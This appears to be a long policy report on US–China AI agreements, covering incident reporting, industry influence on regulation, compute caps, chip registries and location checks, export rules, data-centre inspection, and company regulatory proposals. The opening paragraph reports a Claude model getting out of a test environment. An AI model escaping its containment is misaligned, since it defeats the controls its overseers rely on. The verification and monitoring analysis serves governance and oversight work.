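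But the companies will usually know about an incident first. When a Claude model got out of a test environment, Anthropic had the logs and the American government did not. A warning to Beijing about a similar event would depend on a developer noticing it, judging it serious and telling Washington quickly. The developer might hesitate, since a report could lead to lawsuits or worry investors. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, generally within 15 days, but that is too slow for a crisis between two nuclear powers. The two governments could agree on what counts as an incident and require their own companies to report one within hours. The companies would then keep records for the channel but have no seat at the talks.

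### Studies of how AI companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture American regulation. The experts mostly worried that there would be no regulation, or that it would be weak or favour some goals over others. Most of this is what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

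| Way of influencing policy | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, so that officials take up some questions and neglect others | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics, for example through research funding | 10 |
| Controlling the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Prestige, which makes officials more inclined to defer | 7 |
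| Influence over the media | 7 |

The numbers show how many experts thought of each method, not how well it works. The seventeen experts are also a small group and may have heard the same stories. Still, the ranking is a useful warning about where to look for industry influence. Lobbying leaves records of meetings and spending, but a company that persuades officials to focus on one risk and overlook another may leave none. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government, independent funding for research, and better access for civil society.

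Corporate Europe Observatory found that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with companies or trade associations and 12 with civil society. These counts show unequal access, but not what anyone obtained in the meetings. A paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in 2022, which Time magazine published in 2023, is stronger evidence of influence. In it, OpenAI argued that its general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves, and the European Parliament's later text did not classify them as high-risk. OpenAI sought this outcome and got it, but others had made the same argument, and legislators could have agreed with it on the merits.

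Another European case shows the limits of company influence. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for general-purpose models with self-regulation. Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules, and one of its advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, was a former French digital minister. The three governments won some concessions, but the AI Act kept binding rules for these models. Two of the three had national AI companies they wanted to protect, so it isn't clear how much Mistral influenced the French government and how much the two already agreed.

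Studies that treat the industry as a single bloc also miss its disagreements. Leading the Future, an American campaign fund whose backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has raised more than $100 million and opposes candidates who favour strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Such disagreement may help officials, as it helped the ozone panel, but all these developers want to keep building frontier models.

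## Agreements on computing power: chipmakers, cloud firms and data-centre operators

An agreement on computing power, or compute, would regulate the processing that goes into AI models rather than the models themselves. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The total for a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by how long they run. Parties could agree to report, license or ban runs above a certain total. They could also limit how many chips anyone keeps outside monitored buildings.

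Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that recent treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than recent laws do. One of the most detailed drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI until it is safe. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored sites. A council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist.

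The table converts some of these thresholds into computing time. It assumes that an H100, the Nvidia chip researchers use as a standard for comparison, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in training, about 40% of its peak speed.

| Training total (FLOP) | Where the threshold appears | Time with 16 H100s | Time with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | A 2023 treaty proposal by Miotti and Wasil | 2 days | 25 seconds |
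| 10²² | MIRI draft: needs approval | 18 days | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft: banned | 5 years | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act: presumed systemic risk | 50 years | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked: must report | 500 years | 1 month |

This explains the 16-chip limit. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take five years to complete a banned training run, while 100,000 would take less than a working day.

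The MIRI ban would be very strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the ban would allow, and developers have since used far more. A duty to report large runs, by contrast, would require little more than paperwork. Even a strict cap would not stop AI from advancing, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well, which is much harder to check than a data centre.

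### The companies at each step

Treaty writers are interested in compute because so few companies produce it. The figures below are for late 2025. The one for contract chipmaking comes from TrendForce and the one for cloud services from Synergy Research Group, both market research firms. The one for chip design comes from Epoch AI, a research institute.

| Step | Leading companies | Approximate share |
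|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | ASML (Netherlands) | All |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC (Taiwan) | 70% of revenue |
| AI chip design | Nvidia (United States) | Over 60% of the computing power of all AI chips |
| Cloud services of every kind | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (United States) | 29%, 20% and 13% |

When the ozone treaty began, about 15 manufacturers made the chemicals it controlled, which made it unusually easy to police. Only one company makes advanced lithography machines, but later stages of the computing supply chain are harder to control. Anyone with enough money and electricity can run a data centre, and dozens of smaller cloud companies, known as neoclouds, now rent out Nvidia's chips.

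*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several treat chips as the equivalent of the fissile material in a bomb, the one ingredient that governments can count. The comparison is useful but limited, because a company can rent out a chip over the internet for a dangerous use, which it can't do with enriched uranium.

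### Two earlier papers

Most of what the current drafts would require of companies goes back to two papers. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) described how one country could check another's training runs. Under the scheme, each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the data and settings. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a sample of chips, rerun short stretches of training and check whether the results matched. Inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about, so Shavit also proposed tracking chips from the factory onwards.

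*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposes that cloud firms, which rent chips to developers, should secure the models on their machines, keep records for governments, verify what customers do and cut off those who break the rules.

| Measure | What the company does | What it could hide | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Reports every chip it makes, sells, moves or scraps | Working chips written off as faulty, or sales to front companies | Inspectors at factories and owners' sites |
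| Location check | Builds a signal into the chip, or keeps the chip connected | A copied key, or a smuggled chip reported as broken | An agency running its own servers |
| Cloud reporting | Identifies customers and adds up their use | Its own training runs | Auditors with billing and power records |
| Data-centre inspection | Keeps logs and hosts inspectors | Training disguised as ordinary use | Inspectors from other parties |

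### A registry from factory to scrap

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that key companies in the supply chain register their production sites with a central verifier. From there, a chain of custody could work like this:

1. The factory counts the chips that pass testing and puts a secret key inside each one, which serves as its identity.
2. The chip designer records which server maker receives each chip, and the server maker records which machine it goes into.
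3. At every later sale, the buyer and the seller both file a report, so that one missing report exposes the other.
4. The owner declares the building where the chip runs, and inspectors visit some of those buildings.
5. When a chip fails, the owner returns it or proves its destruction.

Inspectors could check the factory's chip count with the kind of mass balance they use at chemical plants, but a small error could hide thousands of chips. About 60 of the largest AI chips fit on one silicon wafer, so a factory that processes 10,000 wafers starts with 600,000 potential chips. If 70% pass testing, it has 420,000 to sell. If it reports 69%, 6,000 working chips go unreported. Failure rates can easily change by a percentage point without any cheating, and manufacturers guard them as trade secrets, so inspectors would probably have to watch the testing or count the rejects.

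Chips are more likely to leak through sales to front companies than through a dishonest factory. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a smuggling ring that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Its workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Unlike an invoice, a key inside the chip would still identify it after relabelling. But the smuggling would show up in the registry only if somebody later found the chip or it connected to a network.

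A registry that starts now would also miss every chip already sold. Scher and colleagues propose looking for those chips through mandatory reporting, sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and the parties' intelligence agencies. Companies could help with the sales records, but the rest is police and intelligence work. Neither government would show the other all of its methods.

### Location checks

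The simplest technical check on a chip's location measures its response time. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a server in Singapore receives the response in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres and cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away.

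Slow connections can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. The method is less useful near a border, since the same 5-millisecond response to a server in Hanoi could come from southern China. Anyone who copied the key could also respond from Singapore in place of a chip in Shanghai. An owner can also disconnect the chip, which gives inspectors only a reason to visit.

The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require some way of verifying where advanced chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, companies could do this through inspections of facilities, attestations or signals from the chips. These methods differ greatly in strength. An attestation is only the company's own statement, and a law that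 accepted attestations alone would resemble the diamond trade's warranties.

#### What the chip companies said about tracking

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America.

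Foster wants the bill to pass, has nothing in writing, and got no public confirmation from Nvidia. But the company's later behaviour supports him. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. Those records go into audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control agency.

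Under the biased-adviser model, the association's claim about feasibility warranted caution because it came from the people with the most to lose. Officials heard similar claims about replacing CFC-113 in electronics. In both cases, a single well-informed company undercut the industry's position. Congress might have learned the same thing sooner by paying an independent laboratory to test a location check on a few hundred chips.

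*Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's announcement was a change of course. In August 2025 the company had publicly rejected building "kill switches" and back doors into its chips. China's internet regulator had just summoned it over suspected back doors, so tracking threatened its Chinese sales too. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (Newsroom America, 2026) says that when Nvidia launched Fleet Intelligence that December, it would not tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling. A year later it presented the same tool as a way to combat smuggling.

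The timing suggests that Nvidia, like DuPont in 1986, had reason to help shape a rule it could no longer expect to avoid. Jensen Huang, who had returned as Nvidia's chief executive 11 days after resigning, was due to face Congress the next day. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) describes bills that would give lawmakers more oversight of chip exports, require location trackers on some chips and restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment.

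The tool covers just over 100,000 data-centre chips, out of many millions. The new requirement applies to neoclouds abroad but not, for example, to a company that buys servers for its own use. An international agreement would need a different system anyway, since China is unlikely to accept one that an American company runs for American export officials.

### Cloud firms and the remote access rule

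A cloud firm can estimate how much computation a customer used for training without looking at the model, because its billing records show how many chips the customer rented and for how long. A customer renting 5,000 H100s for 60 days could complete about 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to reach the EU's threshold. The firm would report the customer's name and that upper limit, and the authorities could then ask what the customer had used the chips for.

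A customer could split a training run between ten cloud firms. Each would see only a tenth of it, and only a central office that combined their reports would notice. But training one large model requires the chips to exchange data constantly, so splitting the run this way would slow it badly. The more serious gap is that a reporting system that relied on cloud firms would have Google report on itself, because Google trains frontier models on its own chips in its own data centres.

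Until last month, American export law largely did not cover rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling access to computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

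A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms:

- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another listed country.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Linked data centres count as one.
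- A data centre that already served such customers has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, except for deals with qualifying American-owned buyers, which exporters must report.

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million of these units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. At that rate, the threshold is about 760 chips, or 47 times MIRI's limit. A data centre just below the threshold could still complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about 38 days. The rule would keep Chinese developers from renting a frontier cluster at one site, but not from training smaller models.

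The word "knows" in the rule matters more than the number. American export law also counts deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors have to prove it, and a seller who asks few questions leaves little evidence. ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) argues that Nvidia's business never required it to find out where its chips ended up. The rule makes it riskier not to find out, particularly because it also covers a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after the original sale.

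Industry did not write this rule; BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule took effect before companies could file public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to focus their comments on the threshold and on how linked data centres are counted together. These details determine how strict the rule is. Raising the threshold from 12 million units to 120 million would look like a minor edit, but it would let Chinese companies rent 7,600 chips at a site.

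Nvidia says it is applying the rule worldwide and wants Congress to write it into law. It also wants Congress and the administration to limit which chips, and how many, may go to countries of concern. This is only a limited concession, because a quota allows sales that a ban would not. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) already caps licensed shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States.

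### Inspecting a data centre

Reports and location signals do not show what the chips are doing. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to monitored sites, and would start by checking whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests adding cameras, which the inspectors would probably install themselves. Cameras pointed at the chips could show that nobody was adding, removing or altering any of them, or changing the connections between them.

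Shavit's fingerprints would allow spot checks. If a secret training run used 5% of the chips in a large data centre, inspectors who read the logs of 60 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that took part. If the run used only 1% of the chips, they would need to check about 300 for the same chance. This depends on chips that keep trustworthy logs, which Nvidia, Huawei and their rivals would have to design while being subject to inspection themselves.

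The inspectors could also try to account for all of a data centre's computing capacity, as they do with chemicals. In 30 days, 20,000 H100s can do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of useful work. The operator would have to show how much went on approved training, how much on answering users, and how long the chips sat idle. But if the records left 5% unexplained, the gap would be 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for an entire banned run. That would be a more serious problem than an ink factory failing to account for 5% of its thiodiglycol.

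Managed access fits data centres better than it fitted biology laboratories. An operator can let inspectors count chips, read electricity meters and check cables without showing them a model's weights. Rerunning part of a training run is harder, because inspectors then need the weights, the data and the code. Shavit proposed doing the rerun on machines that both sides trust, inside a building the data never leaves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also mentions joint monitoring of network traffic, which could help stop anyone from smuggling the weights out and so protect both the company and the agreement.

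### Smuggling and a 1% leak

In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that buyers monitored themselves very carefully, according to ChinaTechNews. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Governments should keep his first statement in mind when a company assures them that its customers police themselves.

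Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that press reports have linked to possible diversion of chips to China. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia was still investigating. He also wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling". This is probably true, because a seller can examine its customers but has much less power over whoever buys from them. It is also convenient for Nvidia, since it spreads the blame.

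Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled to China are very rough. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the 2024 number between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A working registry would narrow that range.

The diamond industry puts conflict stones at under 1% of its trade and counts that as success, but the same rate would be a serious failure for chips. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped about four million chips of the H100's generation and six million of the next one, Blackwell, counting each Blackwell as two because it contains two pieces of silicon. One per cent of that total is 100,000, the number of H100s in xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis when it opened in 2024. It was then one of the largest training clusters in the world.

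Frontier clusters have grown since. Finke uses gigawatt-scale data centres as a benchmark, and a gigawatt can power roughly 400,000 Blackwell chips, with the computing power of a million H100s. A leak of 100,000 H100s would be about a tenth of that. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips in use at the end of 2025 equalled more than 15 million H100s, and that the total was doubling about every seven months. If that pace held, 1% of the total would now equal nearly half a million H100s.

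How much such a leak matters depends on the agreement. If the parties only have to report large training runs, their own frontier clusters stay well ahead of anything built from smuggled chips. If they cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could pass that limit in seven hours, and its operators might soon have the most capable models in the world. The MIRI draft would therefore need much stronger enforcement than a reporting agreement, in line with Downs and colleagues' argument that deeper agreements generally need stronger enforcement.

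Unlike diamonds, which do harm wherever they are sold, smuggled chips are most dangerous when gathered in one place. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 140 megawatts with cooling, as much as a small city, and gives off nearly all of that as heat. Inspectors may therefore find a large cluster more easily by looking for its power supply than by looking for the chips. But two hundred chips in a warehouse could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about five months without using enough electricity for anyone to notice.

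### What carries over from ships, diamonds and chemical plants

The tanker rules are the most encouraging precedent, because shipyards, classification societies and insurers enforced them as part of their ordinary work. With a location check in every new chip, governments would similarly not have to rely on each buyer's honesty. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia could each refuse to supply anyone who left out the check.

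But a tanker has to call at ports, where authorities can detain it, whereas a chip can stay in the same building for its whole life. Chip suppliers also have less incentive to comply than shipyards did. A shipyard gained nothing from building a tanker without the required tanks when it could sell a legal one at a higher price. A chip seller that turns away a suspect customer may lose the sale, at least when chips are plentiful. When chips are scarce, as they have been for most of the AI boom, the seller loses less by refusing because another buyer is waiting.

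Old chips pose a problem like that of old tankers, which the tanker rules partly solved by setting different requirements for ships of different ages. Chips age faster than ships, and many data centres replace theirs after five or six years. An agreement that began with new chips would therefore cover most of the world's computing power within a few years, if the stock kept growing at close to its present rate. That may be enough for a reporting system, but not for MIRI's draft, under which ten million unregistered older chips would be a continuing danger.

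Diamond warranties suggest that an agreement should not rely on a seller's signed invoice. Fleet Intelligence is stronger because it ties the record to the chip itself, but it still depends on a tool that the seller supplies and the customer operates. An agency could improve on it by using its own servers to time the signals and by making unannounced visits to a sample of sites. Independent checks already exist in American rules on licensed exports to China, which require a laboratory with no financial stake in the deal to test each shipment before it leaves.

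None of these regimes had to deal with military users on the same scale. The American and Chinese armed forces both want AI, and neither is likely to let the other's inspectors into a military data centre. An agreement could exempt those sites, but then a government could move a banned training run to one of them. The chemical treaty at least provides for challenge inspections, even if states have been unwilling to demand them. With compute, the parties would probably use satellites and power consumption to estimate how big a military site was, and disagree about anything those methods couldn't show.

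Chinese suppliers are the other large gap. American export rules bind Nvidia, but they don't make Huawei register its chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chips in 2026. Each is slower than Nvidia's best, but a registry that left them all out would miss a significant amount of computing power. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype of the advanced lithography machine that only ASML sells, although it had not yet produced working chips. The longer governments wait, the less they can rely on a few companies in allied countries.

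A registry would have to include Huawei and its manufacturers on the same terms as Nvidia and TSMC, with inspectors whom both the American and Chinese governments accept. According to one explanation Hatz recounts, the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy failed because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve the American lead. China could reasonably say the same of a compute agreement built from American export controls. It might also accept inspections of its chip factories only in exchange for legal access to better chips. Nvidia would like to sell China those chips, but many in Congress want to prevent it.

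Countries outside the agreement could catch up quickly if they obtained enough chips. Finke notes that the fastest frontier data centre built so far took about four months, and recommends that parties give four months' notice before withdrawing. At that speed, an annual review of the chip registry would come too late. Owners would have to report transfers within days, and the companies that make and sell the chips would usually be the first to know that a large order had gone somewhere unexpected.

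## Agreements on frontier models: who writes the rules, who tests and who can block a release

A cap on computing power limits the size of a training run without anyone having to examine the resulting model. Most plans for frontier models also require someone to judge the model, so governments have to decide who writes the standard, who runs the tests and who can stop a release. Developers have asked for a part in all three.

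### The designs side by side

Three proposals from researchers cover much of the range of options. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose that an international organisation certify governments, on the model of ICAO and the IMO. Scholefield and colleagues conclude their review of treaty proposals by proposing a conditional treaty that allows development above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. In July 2026 Finke assumed a cap on training compute and asked when the parties should relax it.

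The main developers also have plans for AI rules, mostly in American law. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the plans of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft.

| Design | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who pays | Who can say no | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified jurisdictions | A new international organisation | National regulators | Mostly governments | National regulators | Trade with members in chips and AI products |
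| Conditional treaty | The parties | Auditors, overseen by AI safety institutes | Governments, at least for the institutes | The institutes | Whatever the parties decide to withhold |
| Cap with a planned exit | The parties, then a new organisation that sets terms for raising the cap | Experts whom the parties appoint | The parties | The parties, by keeping the cap | Nothing automatic |
| Anthropic | Government and industry | Developers and outside evaluators | Developers | A federal agency | At most, the American market |
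| Google | An industry-funded body under government supervision | Developers, with yearly audits | Developers | No official has a free hand to block | At most, the American market |
| OpenAI | The existing US testing centre | The centre and outside auditors | Government and developers | Unsettled | At most, the American market |
| Meta | Nobody, before release | The government, on partly trained models | Government and developers | The developer | Nothing |

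(Several of the entries on payment are inferences from who would do the work.)

### Certifying governments

Under the certification plan, developers would deal mainly with their own national regulator. The new organisation would check whether each country's rules and enforcement met a common minimum. Members could then refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The organisation could require members to impose these restrictions to be certified. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual problem with sanctions, because governments would have to act together to stop enforcing the rules rather than to start.

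The organisation's board would include states with and without frontier developers, along with people from technical and civil society groups. Developers would get no seats of their own, although two of the paper's twelve authors worked for Microsoft.

Relying on national regulators keeps a developer's secrets within its own country, which should make the plan easier to accept than one that uses foreign inspectors. But it leaves the hardest work to officials who may be too close to a national champion. ICAO's audits, for example, examine governments and were never designed to catch what Boeing hid about the 737 MAX.

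The import ban also looks hard to enforce. Customs officers can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but in 1993 the ozone treaty's parties decided it was not feasible to ban goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any. Similarly, a car part designed with an uncertified model carries no trace of the model. The ban on chip sales is more practical, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

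Trade restrictions are also harder to use against large economies. The American limits on Mexican airlines worked because those airlines needed the American market. Few countries could do without American or Chinese goods, and certificates from the American and Chinese governments would matter most.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. Chinese companies would probably not welcome that approach. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, calls for a system centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, one of its two leaders, also co-wrote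 the certification plan, so that plan and a UN-centred system may be easier to combine than they look.

According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the American government has been running an unpublished framework for releasing frontier models, which exempts Chinese open-weight models that anyone can download. Developers outside the framework currently have an advantage, because an American developer can face a delay that a Chinese competitor avoids.

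### The conditional treaty and the burden of proof

The conditional treaty would require audits of models above its threshold and of their developers' information security and governance. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test models, would oversee the audits. The institutes could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable.

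This gives the power to say no to people who know how to test models, but the tests are not yet good enough to settle many cases. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's institute, which wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not give confident assurance that a system was safe. They also cite Righetti, a researcher, who points out that a model is probably safe with respect to biological weapons if it can't answer questions about dangerous biology, but that a model that can answer them won't necessarily help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti wants tests that could persuade a sceptical public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can do more with the model than without it.

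The burden of proof then matters a great deal. Suppose that 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 8 of them but also 19 of the 190 safe ones. Only 8 of the 27 flagged models, or about 30%, are dangerous.

If the government must show that a flagged model is more likely than not to be dangerous, it can't block any of them on this evidence, and all ten dangerous models are released. If developers must show that a flagged model is safe, 27 models are delayed, 19 of them needlessly, and only two dangerous ones are released. Miotti and Wasil, whose treaty proposal has the lowest threshold in the review, would put the burden on developers. That seems right for the most severe risks, since a government can end a needless delay but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

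### What the companies want

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* is the most detailed plan. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. Developers would hire at least one qualified outside evaluator to review their tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and for AI that automates AI research. The government could block or deter a release that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, with fines tied to worldwide revenue. Amodei's essay of the same title compares this to the way the FAA regulates aircraft.

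In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly, mainly because AI had begun to speed up work on the next generation of AI. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, notes that as recently as January he had thought slowing down essentially impossible. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among developers in democracies, and then an attempt to agree limits with China. Pielemeier and colleagues compare the last step to SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles. Amodei would keep the export controls on chips, which China wants removed.

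In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turns this into five elements for a law, including "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. The timing was good, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But President Trump still opposes most regulation.

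Google prefers a system in which developers certify themselves to an industry-funded, government-supervised Federal AI Regulation Organization before releasing a significantly more capable model. Established audit firms would visit each developer once a year, at first checking mainly whether it had followed its own stated process. A company with a weak process could pass that audit, much as a diamond dealer can repeat a supplier's guarantee in good faith.

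OpenAI would build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's existing testing centre. Pielemeier and colleagues found that the company had not addressed whether the centre should be able to halt a release. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) gives a slightly different account, reporting in July that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all wanted one body able to restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. It is easier to agree that some body should have this power than to name an agency and give it a legal test to apply.

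Meta rejects review before release and argues that the United States could lose its lead if there were a delay of even a month. It offers instead to lend the government technical staff and partly trained models during training. Officials would see models earlier than under most of the other plans, but would have no way to act on what they saw. Microsoft made the oldest and strictest proposal for blocking releases in 2023, when it called for a regulator that would license both the release of powerful models and the data centres that train them.

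Smaller competitors have objected to the largest developers' calls for regulation. Pielemeier and colleagues cite a Cohere post on who gets to define the rules. The worry is reasonable, since Stigler expected established firms to seek rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would spare small companies the cost, but a company that grew past them would have to meet standards that its biggest rivals had helped write.

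### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the framework the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill and the framework differ in important ways. The details of the bill below come from Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

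| | Published framework | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for blocking a model | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
| Who blocks it | The government, with safeguards against misuse | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
| Outside evaluators | Qualified, under standards that governments and industry develop | Registered with the Commerce Department |
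| State laws | Congress may override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Overrides some laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

The word "imminent" would exclude many of the risks that worry people most. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people sometime in the next two years. The expected number of deaths is 500, ten times the draft's threshold, but a court could easily find that the harm was not imminent.

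Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. He also thinks the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. His concern has some support, because the draft would bar every agency and official except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, and the department would have to act through a court. The Center for American Progress reports that the government had already used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks. If the draft's ban covers export controls, Anthropic was proposing to remove a power that officials had recently used against it.

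Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company had shared the draft with only a few congressional offices and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He added that some ideas, such as slowing development, were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it will accept. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument, because negotiators tend to start from whatever text they have. The diamond industry's working paper, for example, became the basis of the Kimberley Process.

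By 20 October Anthropic had told legislators that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. No rule has changed, so none of this is capture. But outsiders got that promise within four days of reading the text. Without the leak, they might not have seen the text until Congress had adopted parts of it.

### Advising on thresholds

The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Some add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train a model. Parties would need technical advice to choose a threshold and to revise it as developers learned to get the same performance from less computation. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that takes 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ in three years, and a fixed limit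 of 10²⁵ would allow it.

Large developers know best how fast this is happening, but they would gain by understating it. The ozone panel had the same problem with the makers of CFCs and excluded their employees for its first two years. A threshold panel could also begin without staff from developers whose models exceed the limit. It could appoint academics, former employees and engineers from smaller companies that the limit doesn't affect, some of whom would want it enforced on their rivals. These members' knowledge would quickly go out of date, so the panel would also need the power to demand efficiency figures from the large developers.

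Raising a limit calls for more caution than setting one. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet whatever condition would relax a limit, whether or not this makes AI safer. If the condition were a score on a particular test, developers would train their models to pass it.

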